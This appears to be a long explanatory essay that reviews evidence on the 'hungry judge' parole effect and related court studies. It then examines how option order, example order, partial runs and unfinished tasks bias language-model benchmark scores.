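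Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their earlier review of published experiments found an apparently strong effect, with an average *d* of 0.62. Another team then corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects and estimated an effect close to zero. A joint test by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, found a *d* of 0.04.

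A later, larger project, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), combined results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people and found a *d* of 0.06, which did not differ significantly from zero. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.3. Englert and Bertrams argued that even this test did not settle whether ego depletion exists.

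Supporters of the theory now argue that many of the first tasks were too short or too easy to tire anyone. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, recommends longer and more demanding tasks and considers the effect well established. The best recent evidence for this view comes from *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task in which they had to look away from a target whenever it appeared. They then did a second task, responding to some signals but not to others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, with no sign that it varied between samples.

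Parole sessions were at least as long, averaging about 47 minutes in the morning, for about eight cases, and about 68 minutes before lunch. So the weak results from short laboratory tasks do not rule out some depletion in judges. But holding back a response to a signal is very different from granting parole, and people who make more mistakes in the laboratory when tired would not necessarily become harsher in court.

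If judges grew harsher by as much as Dang and colleagues' participants lost self-control, the rate of favourable rulings would fall from 65% to about 50% by the end of a session. That is less than a quarter of the published fall, but about one in seven prisoners heard at the end would still lose a favourable ruling because they were heard late.

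## What did later court data show?

Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, two of the three researchers behind the 2011 study, returned to the Israeli parole boards with new co-authors and new case files. This team, Meier and colleagues, found that favourable rulings again became rarer as a session went on, but the fall was about half as large as in the 2011 graph. Their main question was whether early release keeps people from returning to prison. To answer it, they needed something that changed a prisoner's chance of parole without otherwise affecting his later life, and his place in the queue seemed to meet that condition. Their main result therefore depends on the order being close to random, which gave them a reason to test the critics' objections in detail but also an interest in rejecting them.

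### The new parole files

The team copied 2,360 cases by hand from the 2005, 2006 and 2008 files, covering nine judges. They excluded 779 cases that the boards had postponed, 91 in which the lawyer and the prosecution had agreed on the outcome, and 454 that were not new parole requests. They also removed cases with missing or contradictory records and cases of prisoners sentenced to more than eight years. That left 804 rulings from 82 days, 58% of them favourable. A confidentiality agreement with the courts bars the team from sharing the files, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

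In the raw data, the favourable rate falls from about 60% at the start of a session to around 30% at the far end of the curve, but few prisoners wait that long. A straight line fitted to the data drops 2.13 percentage points per position, so a 30-point fall takes about 14 further cases, while the average position is about six. Adjusting for the judge, the session, the day of the week and the facts in the file reduces the drop to 1.38 points per position, which would make the eleventh prisoner's chance about 14 points lower than the first's. A depletion effect as strong as the one in Dang and colleagues' experiments would lower the rate by about 15 points, so the size of the fall is no longer evidence against a psychological cause.

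The treatment of deferrals explains part of the difference from the 2011 curve. When critics left deferrals out of the original data, they found a fall of 33 points. The new analysis also leaves them out and finds a raw fall of about 30 points. The two results are fairly close, though the comparison is rough because the late groups cover different positions. Meier and colleagues suggest instead that the 2011 fall was steeper because the earlier paper cut the last 5% of cases. This is less convincing, since Daljord and colleagues restored most of the late positions and the rate in the original data still fell to about zero.

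In an appendix, the team counted postponements as denials, as the 2011 study had done. Postponements became more common later in the session, and the drop grew from 1.38 to 1.61 points per position. That is about 16 points over ten positions, far from a fall to zero. The check added only 214 cases, although the boards had postponed 779, so it may understate how much postponement contributed.

### Lawyers again

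Meier and colleagues checked 12 variables and found that 11 of them, including earlier imprisonments, sentence length and behaviour in prison, had no clear relationship with a case's position in the hearing order. The exception was the share of prisoners with a lawyer, which fell by about three percentage points with each later position.

The critics were therefore right that prisoners without a lawyer tended to come later. This fits badly with the new account from officials, who told the team that the Israel Prison Service had set the order at random, apart from some changes when vans or lawyers were late. A random order would have spread the lawyers' clients evenly over the session.

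The new figures allow an estimate of how much representation could explain. Judges granted parole to 73% of prisoners with a lawyer and 46% of those without, a gap of 27 points. If the share with a lawyer falls by three points per position, the favourable rate should fall by

0.03 × 27 ≈ 0.8 points per position,

even if the judges never change. That is nearly two fifths of the raw drop of 2.13 points. It is also close to the 0.75 points by which the drop shrank when the team added all its controls. The 2011 exchange had lacked an estimate of this kind. In these files, sorting by representation made a real difference but left more than half of the trend.

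The table shows how the trend changes with the cases compared. Every row except the first includes the controls.

| Rulings compared | Points lost per position | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 804, without controls | 2.13 | ±0.76 |
| All 804 | 1.38 | ±0.63 |
| Prisoners with a lawyer (336) | 1.65 | ±1.04 |
| Prisoners without a lawyer (468) | 1.25 | ±0.86 |
| Only prisoners in the same session on the same day | 1.65 | ±1.00 |
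| Without the first three cases of each session (495) | 0.94 | ±0.98 |
| Without the last three cases of each session (616) | 0.90 | ±0.78 |
| Without the last five minutes of each session (581) | 0.97 | ±0.82 |

The rate fell both among prisoners with a lawyer and among those without. The critics also claimed that boards finished one prison's list before eating. If a session held only one prison's cases, comparing prisoners within it removes any difference between prisons, and the trend did not shrink in that comparison. The team also adjusted for each lawyer's experience, measured by their number of cases in the data, and the drop was 1.34 points. This adjustment does not address the possibility that well-prepared lawyers arrive early, because a lawyer's number of cases is a poor measure of preparation.

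To check whether chance could explain the trend, the team shuffled the positions at random 500 times and refitted the model each time. They compared t-values, which measure a trend relative to its uncertainty. Only 1% of the shuffled orders gave a t-value beyond 2.9 in either direction, while the real order gave 4.3, so chance is a poor explanation. The test cannot show that the judges caused the trend, because shuffling would also remove a trend caused by the way strong and weak cases were ordered.

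### Breaks and case length

The new files show no sign that sessions opened with long cases, which Glöckner's account of break timing would lead us to expect. Case length changed by 0.04 minutes per position, with a margin of error of about 0.3 minutes either way. Controlling for the length of the previous case also made little difference to the trend. These results are strong evidence against selective dropout as the main cause.

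The last three rows of the table are harder to interpret. If the timing of breaks had produced the whole trend, removing the first or last few cases should have brought it close to zero, but it shrank by about a third. Meier and colleagues treat this as a success, but a drop of that size means break timing may have had some effect, and without the first three cases the trend is no longer clearly different from zero. Removing the last cases is also an imperfect test, because Glöckner had shown that doing so can itself help create a decline.

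### Differences that the files do not record

The files don't record what people said at the hearings or whether a prisoner had other charges pending. The team calculated that such unrecorded factors would have to be more than three times as strongly related to position as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. This is reassuring only if the recorded factors are a good guide to the unrecorded ones, and judges learn a good deal at hearings that the files don't predict.

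The reoffending data raise a further doubt. With each later position in a session, prisoners were 0.89 percentage points more likely to return to prison. Meier and colleagues infer that some of these prisoners missed parole because of their position, and that the extra time in prison made them more likely to reoffend. If so, dividing the rise in reoffending by the 1.38-point drop in parole implies that parole would cut the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points for a prisoner whose ruling depended on his position.

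That is a very large effect, given that only 42% of all prisoners returned. An ordinary comparison with the same controls puts the benefit of parole at 12 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that prisoners on the borderline of parole may benefit unusually strongly from early release. Another possibility is that the prisoners heard later were riskier in ways the judges could see but the files did not record. Boards would then refuse them more often, and they would reoffend more often, even if the judges never tired. The estimate is too imprecise to decide between these explanations, because its margin of error runs from 13 points to more than 100.

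The fall also came almost entirely from the 472 prisoners whose files described their behaviour in prison. Their drop was about two points per position, while the drop among the other 332 was 0.36 points and not clearly different from zero. Perhaps judges had less discretion in those 332 cases, but general tiredness does not obviously predict the difference.

### Does granting parole tire a judge?

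In the original data, judges who had granted more requests were more likely to grant the next one, the opposite of what the depletion theory predicts. Daljord and colleagues estimated that each further case in a session lowered the odds of a grant by about 34%, while each earlier grant in the same session raised them by about 43%. Together, these estimates mean that the odds fell by about a third after a refusal but by only 6% after a grant.

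Differences between judges could explain part of this pattern. Suppose one judge's favourable rate falls from 70% to 50% over a session and another's falls from 70% to 10%. A model that assumes the same average decline for both will underestimate the first judge's favourable rate late in the session. This judge has also granted more requests by then, so the earlier grants seem to explain the higher rate. In a model with a separate rate of decline for each judge, an earlier grant raised the odds of a favourable ruling by only about 19% on average, but the theory requires it to lower them. Two of the eight judges showed no clear fall within sessions or recovery after breaks.

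The newer parole files show a similar pattern. A judge who had granted a larger share of requests that day was more likely to grant the next one, although the previous ruling alone had no clear influence.

Runs of similar cases would have the same result. If a lawyer's strong clients come one after another, one grant predicts the next without any change in the judge. Daljord and colleagues could not exclude this, because their analysis assumes that the order was random. They did find that accounting for the recorded facts left the decline unchanged, and that those facts alone could not reproduce the rise and fall over the day. Without random order, though, the data are not a good test of the theory. If the order was random, the theory cannot hold for all eight judges, but the evidence on most of them individually is inconclusive.

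### Pretrial release in an American city

Rachlinski had wanted to see a similar result from another group of judges. The largest test is *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), which covers 96,318 hearings before 41 judges in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. At these hearings, held soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant without conditions until the next court date. Judges granted this release in 58% of cases. In most of the others they set bail, which few defendants could pay immediately.

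This court's meal breaks have fixed times, so judges do not choose their breaks to suit the cases, which avoids a problem with the parole data. The day shift stops for lunch from 1 pm to 2:15 pm, and the evening shift stops for dinner from 9:15 pm to 10:15 pm. However, the order of hearings is not random and mostly follows the time of arrest, because the law requires a hearing within 24 hours.

The raw release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 am and 11 am. Most of that fall came from changes in the mix of cases, such as the charges and the defendants' criminal records. The researchers adjusted for these with two models, one predicting the time of a hearing from the facts of the case and the other predicting the judge's decision. This method is sound if either model is right and the records contain every factor that matters. After the adjustment, release rates fell by about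 six points between 10 am and 1 pm, and by about the same amount between 6 pm and 9:15 pm. They did not fall in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

Meals did not restore leniency either. The release rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before it, with a 95% interval from about 2 points lower to 3 points higher. That interval excludes a recovery even a tenth as large as the one on the 2011 graph. This comparison is more trustworthy than the one across the whole morning because defendants on either side of the break had similar records and charges. The evidence on dinner is weaker because judges sometimes worked through it.

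Releasing a defendant may not be the harder choice in this court, so Shroff and Vamvourellis also looked at how often judges agreed with the prosecutor, on the theory that tired judges go along with the request in front of them. Across 39,157 hearings, agreement did not clearly change with time or after lunch. However, the data exclude cases that ended at the hearing with a dismissal or a guilty plea. If tired judges changed how often that happened, the data would not show it, and the mix of remaining cases would also shift.

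### Traffic courts and asylum courts

Hemrajani and Hobert (2024) found a result closer to the parole study's in Arkansas traffic courts. For *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, they collected the records of traffic cases from the state's most populous county for 2019 and 2020. About 16,500 charges reached a hearing. Most came up at an arraignment, a first hearing at which the driver enters a plea, and the arraignments they watched lasted about a minute each. A tired judge can let the charge stand, since it usually rests on a police officer's evidence.

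The chance that a judge would dismiss a charge at arraignment fell by about three percentage points with each hour of the session, from around 30% at the start to under 18% at the end. Fines did not change with time. Trials, which usually take an hour or two, showed no such fall. Hemrajani and Hobert had expected this difference because trials involve higher stakes and more deliberation. But they had only 1,793 charges at trial, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

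The researchers also could not randomise the order of cases. Court staff said the order was unrelated to the charges, and that clerks called drivers in the order they had processed them. If drivers with their documents ready get through the clerk's desk sooner, the easiest dismissals will come first. The study adjusted for the type of offence and whether the driver had a lawyer, but not for how prepared the driver was. Its measure of time is also approximate, because it counts from the official start of each session.

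Asylum courts showed the opposite pattern. Meier and colleagues cite *Best to Be Last*, a 2019 paper in which Plonsky and colleagues found that judges who decided up to five cases a day were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. One possible reason is a contrast effect, in which a judge compares each case with those just before it. Daljord and colleagues mention other research, which found that judges were less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, as if they believed that a run of similar rulings was due to end. In the parole data, a grant made the next one more likely.

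These courts differ in their caseloads, stakes and which choice counts as easy, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. But they do not support a general rule that judges grow harsher until they eat. Only one of these studies had fixed meal times and directly compared decisions before and after them, and it found no recovery after lunch.

### The hungry judge as an argument for AI in courts

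By the time most of these results appeared, people were regularly citing the 2011 study to argue for using AI in law. Chatziathanasiou found such citations in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces, usually in response to the worry that algorithms are biased. In 2017, for example, the economist Jennifer Doleac answered that worry by saying that humans are biased too, and that judges' decisions are far less favourable just before lunch.

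Commercial software such as COMPAS gives judges a risk assessment of a defendant. Such a tool can disadvantage a racial group even if it never sees a defendant's race, because other facts about the defendant are correlated with race. Outsiders cannot easily inspect how it works, and judges may trust its scores too much. Chatziathanasiou argues that the hungry judge distorts the comparison between judges and algorithms, because almost any algorithm looks better than a judge whose decisions depend on when they last ate. He calls this "problem gerrymandering", which means describing a problem selectively so that a favoured solution seems to fit it. He argues that if Israeli legislators had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, they would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem.

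He also thinks the story does harm when people use it only for effect, because courts depend on public trust. Far-right populists in Germany have cited the hungry judges to demand less money for the judiciary and harsher sentences.

The fall from 65% to nearly zero is no longer credible as a measure of the judges' bias, and the evidence doesn't establish that hunger or depletion caused it. But a smaller fall has appeared again in the newer parole files, and researchers can still reasonably disagree about whether it comes from the judges or from differences between the cases. Chatziathanasiou concluded in 2022 that, on the evidence he had discussed, there was no hungry judge effect, but that conclusion now goes too far.

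His objection to the policy argument applies even if the effect is not zero. If judges do become somewhat harsher during a session, courts could require more breaks, as Meier and colleagues suggest, or limit the hours a judge sits without one, as Hemrajani and Hobert recommend. Using software to replace or guide judges would require evidence that it makes fewer or less serious errors in the same cases, and none of these studies tested that.

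## Does the order of options and examples change a model's benchmark score?

An evaluator can ask a model the same question again and change only the order of the options or examples. A test like this was impossible in the parole study, because no researcher could bring the same prisoner before the same board twice, once early in a session and once late.

A model's answer can depend on the order of material within a prompt, such as the options in a multiple-choice question or the solved questions, called worked examples, that many benchmarks put before the real one. The order of questions in the benchmark file usually has no effect on the answers, because most benchmark programs send each question in a separate prompt. It can still affect the score if a run stops early and only the first questions count.

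### Early tests with reordered options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the option orders that most raised or lowered the scores of two OpenAI models. On logic puzzles with three options, GPT-4 scored 92% in the original order, 97% with the most favourable orders and 84% with the least favourable. The older InstructGPT scored 64% in the original order, but its score ranged from 25% to 99% depending on the orders used.

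These ranges exaggerate how far a score would move in practice, because the researchers chose the orders knowing the correct answers. Suppose a program picks at random among three options each time it sees a question. Over all six possible orders, it would be right at least once on 91% of the questions and right every time on almost none. The gap between those two figures would be about 91 points, even though order has no effect on the program. If the options were instead shuffled once at random, its expected score would be a third.

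*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports how models' scores on MMLU changed when every correct answer was moved to the same letter. MMLU is a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. LLaMA 30B scored 53% on the original questions, 68% when the correct answer was always A and 41% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67% on the original questions, and its scores after the move ranged from 61% at D to 74% at C. GPT-3.5 Turbo led by 14 points on the original questions, but LLaMA 30B scored higher when every correct answer was A.

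### How the answer key changes the score

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and picks A whenever it doesn't know. If the correct answers fall evenly on the four letters, A is right for a quarter of the remaining 40%, and the model scores 70%. If A is never correct, it scores 60%. In general, if A is correct for a share *a* of the questions the model doesn't know, its score is

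60 + 40*a* per cent.

With an even answer key, this model scores 70%, the same as if it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer. An uneven key helps some models and hurts others, because they favour different positions. In tests for *SCOPE (2025)*, for example, ChatGPT and Llama models mostly favoured the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. The table adds an invented second model, which knows 64% of the answers and picks D for the rest.

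| Where the correct answers fall | Knows 60%, otherwise picks A | Knows 64%, otherwise picks D |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on each letter | 70% | 73% |
| 35% on A, 15% on D | 74% | 69% |
| None on A, a third on each other letter | 60% | 76% |

The second model knows more, but it loses when the key has too many As.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give a general version of this calculation. They ask each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option appears once at every letter. This is a form of counterbalancing, which means using each order equally often so that position effects cancel or can be measured. The score when the correct answer always stands at letter *j* is then

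*A*<sub>j</sub> = *S* + *F* × *h*<sub>j</sub>.

Here *S* is the share of questions the model gets right in every rotation. *F* is the flip rate, the share of questions on which its chosen option changes. *h*<sub>j</sub> is the share of those questions that it gets right when the correct answer is at letter *j*. In the example, *S* is 60%, *F* is 40%, and *h* is 1 for A and 0 for the other letters. The model therefore scores 100% when every correct answer is at A and 60% when every correct answer is at B, C or D.

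The same thing happened in their data when Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was option A.

An answer key that uses each letter about equally often should therefore keep average scores stable, and several tests support this. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling the options changed DeepSeek V3's average over six medical datasets from 66.7% to 67.0%. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), some models tended not to choose D, but the answer key was roughly even, and their ordinary scores were very close to their average over all four placements of the correct answer.

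Changing the order of the options can change many of a model's answers while barely changing the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measured how often a model chose "unknown" on questions about social bias. Using one fixed order instead of all three rotations changed the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions. An evaluator can ignore these switches unless they are studying individual answers.

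Rotation also can't remove clues in the options themselves. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models only the answer options from legal questions. Averaging over all four positions of the correct answer changed the scores by at most about two points, so a preference for one position did not explain them.

### Letter or position?

A model that keeps choosing A may favour the letter or the first position in the list. Zheng and colleagues separated these two effects by changing the labels. For each letter, they calculated the share of questions the model got right when that letter was correct, and took the standard deviation of these shares. The standard deviation should be close to zero for a model that favours no letter.

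For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. The researchers then shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. This should even out any preference for a position, because each letter could appear anywhere in the list, but the standard deviation only fell to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore mainly favoured certain letters rather than positions. LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B still showed a pronounced preference without letters, so position mattered for them too.

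Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, were less sure that the two causes can be separated. They replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, then shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. The models' preferences changed unpredictably in both cases, and the researchers could not say how much each cause contributed.

The order of the implausible options can matter as well. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, only a few of which the model treated as plausible. Shuffling all 20 changed 17.8% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Shuffling only the implausible options changed 15.3%. A preference for certain letters or positions among the plausible options can't explain these changes, because every plausible option kept its letter and place.

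Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models, which answered without writing out any reasoning. They found that reordering the options changed a model's answer most often when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. In those uncertain cases, the model's preference for certain letters mostly determined which option it chose. On benchmarks with at least three options, scores differed by an average of 16.7 points between the best and worst letter for the correct answer.

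Correcting for each model's average letter preference cut this gap to 9.6 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining the probabilities from each order and its reverse cut the gap to 8.2 points and lowered the flip rate considerably. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, so a model can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

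### How much remains in current models?

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the MMLU experiment with newer models, moving all the correct answers to one letter at a time. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's scores with its best and worst letters. The models either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first, with or without five worked examples.

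| Model | At once | At once, with examples | With reasoning | With reasoning and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

When GPT-5.2 answered immediately and without examples, its gap was 3.6 points, compared with about 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Both gaps were measured with extreme answer keys, so the effect should be much smaller on an ordinary benchmark whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options.

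Having models write out their reasoning narrowed the gap for most of them, but not for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's gap grew to 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even with reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4's stayed below four points in all five languages tested. A small gap in English is therefore weak evidence of a small gap in other languages.

According to Li and colleagues, "thinking" models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are nearly immune to position bias. But the team tested thinking mode only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and V4 had little bias for it to remove.

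*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) found the opposite in a nine-billion-parameter model. On two-option questions about social stereotypes, swapping the options changed 40–67% of its answers with thinking on, depending on the category, and 18–27% with thinking off. The run without thinking had a limit of 32 tokens (pieces of words). If the same limit applied with thinking on, it may have cut off the reasoning before the model answered. In the same tests, gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model, changed only 2.5–6.4% of its answers.

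The effect of order also depends on difficulty. Ok and colleagues found that accurate models change their answers much less often. On the easy tasks in *Maya a1* (2026), Gemma 4 31B classified short texts with at least 96% accuracy, and rotating the options changed its answer for no more than 2.4% of the texts.

Many commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer isn't always due to the new order. Ok and colleagues checked this with three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions, comparing pairs of calls that used the same order with pairs that used different orders.

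| Model | Answers that differ, same order | Answers that differ, new order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed than when the same order was repeated. Over four rotations, its answer changed at least once on 34% of the questions. That figure overstates its sensitivity to order, because repeating the same order produced four fifths as much disagreement as reordering did. The same problem affects any count of changed answers from a study that never repeats an order, if the model's answers vary between runs.

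### Changes in leaderboard rank

Small changes in scores can still reorder a leaderboard. Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, after editing questions with options that referred to other options, such as "both A and B". Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, and Llama 2 13B Chat rose from ninth to fifth.

The three subjects contain only about 300 questions, so some of these moves mean little. After the shuffle, the models in fourth and sixth place were less than a point apart, a difference of about two questions. Yi-6B's loss of 8.3 points is harder to attribute to chance. The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to eight places, also covers changes other than option order, such as new answer symbols and a different scoring method.

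Putting every correct answer in the same position can move a model from last place to first. On the full MMLU, Llama 2 7B came last of the 11 models with 42%. When every correct answer was A, it scored 66% and came first, just ahead of a model with 34 billion parameters. When every correct answer was D, it scored 23%, slightly worse than random guessing.

The newer test by Ok and colleagues kept ordinary answer keys and rotated all the options together. Of the pairs of models on a benchmark, 15.4% swapped places in at least one rotation. Combining each order with its reverse reduced this to 10.6%, but correcting for letter preference did not reduce it. Many of these models are small and answered without reasoning, so the figure is probably too high for the strongest current models. Even so, a lead of less than a point measured with only one option order is weak evidence that one model is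 better.

### The order of worked examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four labelled film reviews and asked them to label new ones as positive or negative. They tried all 24 orders of the four examples. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave far too many reviews the same label.

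No order was good for every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a GPT-2 model but 51.6% with the next smaller version. An evaluator who picks an order that suits one model may therefore put another at a disadvantage.

The effect is usually smaller in newer models. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-5 nano with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Changing only the order gave a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average, almost as much as the 2.3 points from changing the examples. For GPT-5 nano, the standard deviation was 2.3 points from changing the order and 2.0 from changing the examples.

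That design did not test any order more than once, so some of the variation may have nothing to do with order. Each score came from 500 questions. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each question right on every run, its score would vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 points even if the prompt never changed. Real models vary less than this because they get many questions right every time or wrong every time. Repeating the same order would have measured how much their scores vary when the order stays the same.

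Adding examples can make order matter more. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with up to 128 examples, trying each set of examples in five random orders. Scores varied little on classification tasks. On mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where the examples included worked solutions, the variation grew with the number of examples, even for a model in thinking mode. Arranging the examples so that each led smoothly to the next raised the score on one mathematics task by up to 5.4 points. A model that reasons may therefore be less sensitive to the order of options but still sensitive to the order of examples.

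Examples can also give away the answer letter. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, made 1,000 four-option questions out of random words and chose the "correct" answers at random, so guessing would score about 25%. They moved the correct answers in both the examples and the test questions to the same letter. Some models scored above 95% by following the pattern in the examples, and no model averaged below 40%.

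The team then replaced the letters with dashes and had the models write out their chosen option. Several models fell close to 25%, although some stayed near 50%. On five real benchmarks, the same change cut the variance between placements to about a third of its original value on average, but it made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

Evaluators can often avoid the effect of example order by leaving the examples out. In the 2026 MMLU experiments by Li and colleagues, adding five worked examples did not improve overall scores when the models wrote out their reasoning.

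## Can unfinished runs, server load or time of day bias a score?

A program that puts each test question in a separate prompt can still report a misleading score. It may ask only some of the questions, lose some answers, or query the model while the server is slow or faulty.

Unfinished runs, server load and time of day can add noise or bias to a score. Averaging several runs reduces noise, which has no fixed direction, but if the runs share the same conditions, it doesn't reduce bias, which shifts every score the same way.

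### Taking the first items in the file

Evaluators often run only part of a benchmark to save time or money. This works if the part resembles the whole, but many files group their questions by subject or difficulty. Suppose a file has 200 easy questions followed by 300 hard ones, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Its score on the full file is (180 + 150) / 500, or 66%. An evaluator who runs only the first 200 questions gets 90%, and one who runs the first 300 gets 77%. The score on a random sample of 200 would usually be within about five points of 66%.

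Testing every model on the same first 200 questions seems fair but can still produce the wrong ranking. Suppose a second model gets 88% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right. It scores two points below the first model on the first 200 questions but five points above it on the whole file.

Common evaluation tools leave this problem to the user. One of the most widely used, lm-evaluation-harness, has an option that limits how many examples to run per task. Its *CLI Reference* labels this option "for testing only" and lists no option for shuffling the test items, although users can specify exactly which items to run. A related tool for models that also handle images, lmms-eval, has a similar limit, which keeps the first items of each task, according to its *User Guide*.

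How much a question limit biases a score depends on what counts as a task. In lm-evaluation-harness, each of MMLU's 57 subjects is a separate task, so a limit of 10 runs the first ten questions from each subject, or 570 in all. Grouping questions by subject therefore doesn't bias the score, but sorting them by difficulty within a subject still would.

Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets users run a set number of items or a range, such as items 10 to 20. It shuffles items only if the user asks, according to UK AISI's reference page *inspect eval*. The user can also supply a seed, a number that makes the shuffle repeatable. UK AISI's *Datasets* recommends shuffling to vary which items a trial run uses.

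Other software makes random selection the default. When a user of Comet's prompt-tuning tool asks for 50 items, the program shuffles the item labels with a fixed seed and takes the first 50. If the items have no labels, it uses the order of the file.

A run that stops early can leave a different kind of unrepresentative sample. Inspect works on all the items in parallel by default, so halfway through it has mostly collected the answers the model finished fastest, rather than simply the first in the file. The fastest answers will often be to the easy items.

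### What to do with unfinished tasks

Time limits, token limits and crashes can remove long tasks from an AI run, much as the upcoming break kept long cases out of late positions in Glöckner's simulation. This usually makes the score too high, because long tasks tend to be hard.

Suppose the model from the earlier example finishes all 200 easy questions but runs out of time on 100 of the 300 hard ones. Without a time limit, it would have got 30 of those 100 right. Its score depends on how the evaluator handles the 100 unfinished questions.

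| Treatment of the 100 unfinished questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 300 of 400 | 75% |
| Count them all as wrong | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Count them all as right | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| Run them again without a limit | 330 of 500 | 66% |

If a model answers *c* of *N* questions correctly and leaves *u* unfinished, its score without a limit must lie between *c*/*N*, which counts every unfinished question as wrong, and (*c* + *u*)/*N*, which counts them all as right. In this example the range is 60% to 80%. The figure of 75% falls inside it but is nine points too high, and readers who saw only the published score would have no reason to suspect this.

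Leaving out unfinished questions can also reward a model for not finishing. If another model completes only 300 of the 500 questions and gets 240 right, it scores 80%, which beats the first model's 75%. If unfinished questions count as wrong, it scores 48% and the first model scores 60%.

How to score an unfinished task depends on why it did not finish. If the benchmark is meant to measure what a model can do in an hour, running out of time is a failure. If a machine broke down for reasons unrelated to the model, the evaluator should run the task again. Many cases fall in between, such as a crash caused by the model's program using too much memory.

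Developers sometimes publish scores with items missing. SWE-bench Verified, for example, asks models to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of them because of infrastructure trouble. If a model scored 70% on those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the other 23. That difference could change the ranking on a leaderboard where a point or two separates the top models.

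By default in Inspect, an error in any task makes the whole evaluation fail. Users can instead allow a set share of errors, retry failed tasks, or score tasks that ended in an error. Another setting treats a model's refusal as an error. Evaluators who use it while allowing errors should check how refused questions are scored, because those questions could be left out of the result.

### Memory and time limits in coding tests

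The choice of limits matters most for agentic benchmarks, in which a model works on a computer over many steps, writing programs and running tests. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks from one such benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, with six different allowances of memory and processing power.

Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. The error rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no cap.

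The score didn't change significantly between the strict setting and the threefold allowance. Most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway, so counting them as failures gave nearly the right score. Leaving out the 5.8% of tasks that crashed would have biased the score upward. For example, a score of 60% with crashes counted as failures would have risen to about 64%.

With more than three times the recommended resources, the extra memory began to help the model solve problems. Going from three times the recommended resources to no cap raised the success rate by almost four points but reduced errors by only 1.6, so at least two points of the gain must have come from tasks that had not crashed before. The total gain over the strict setting was six points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

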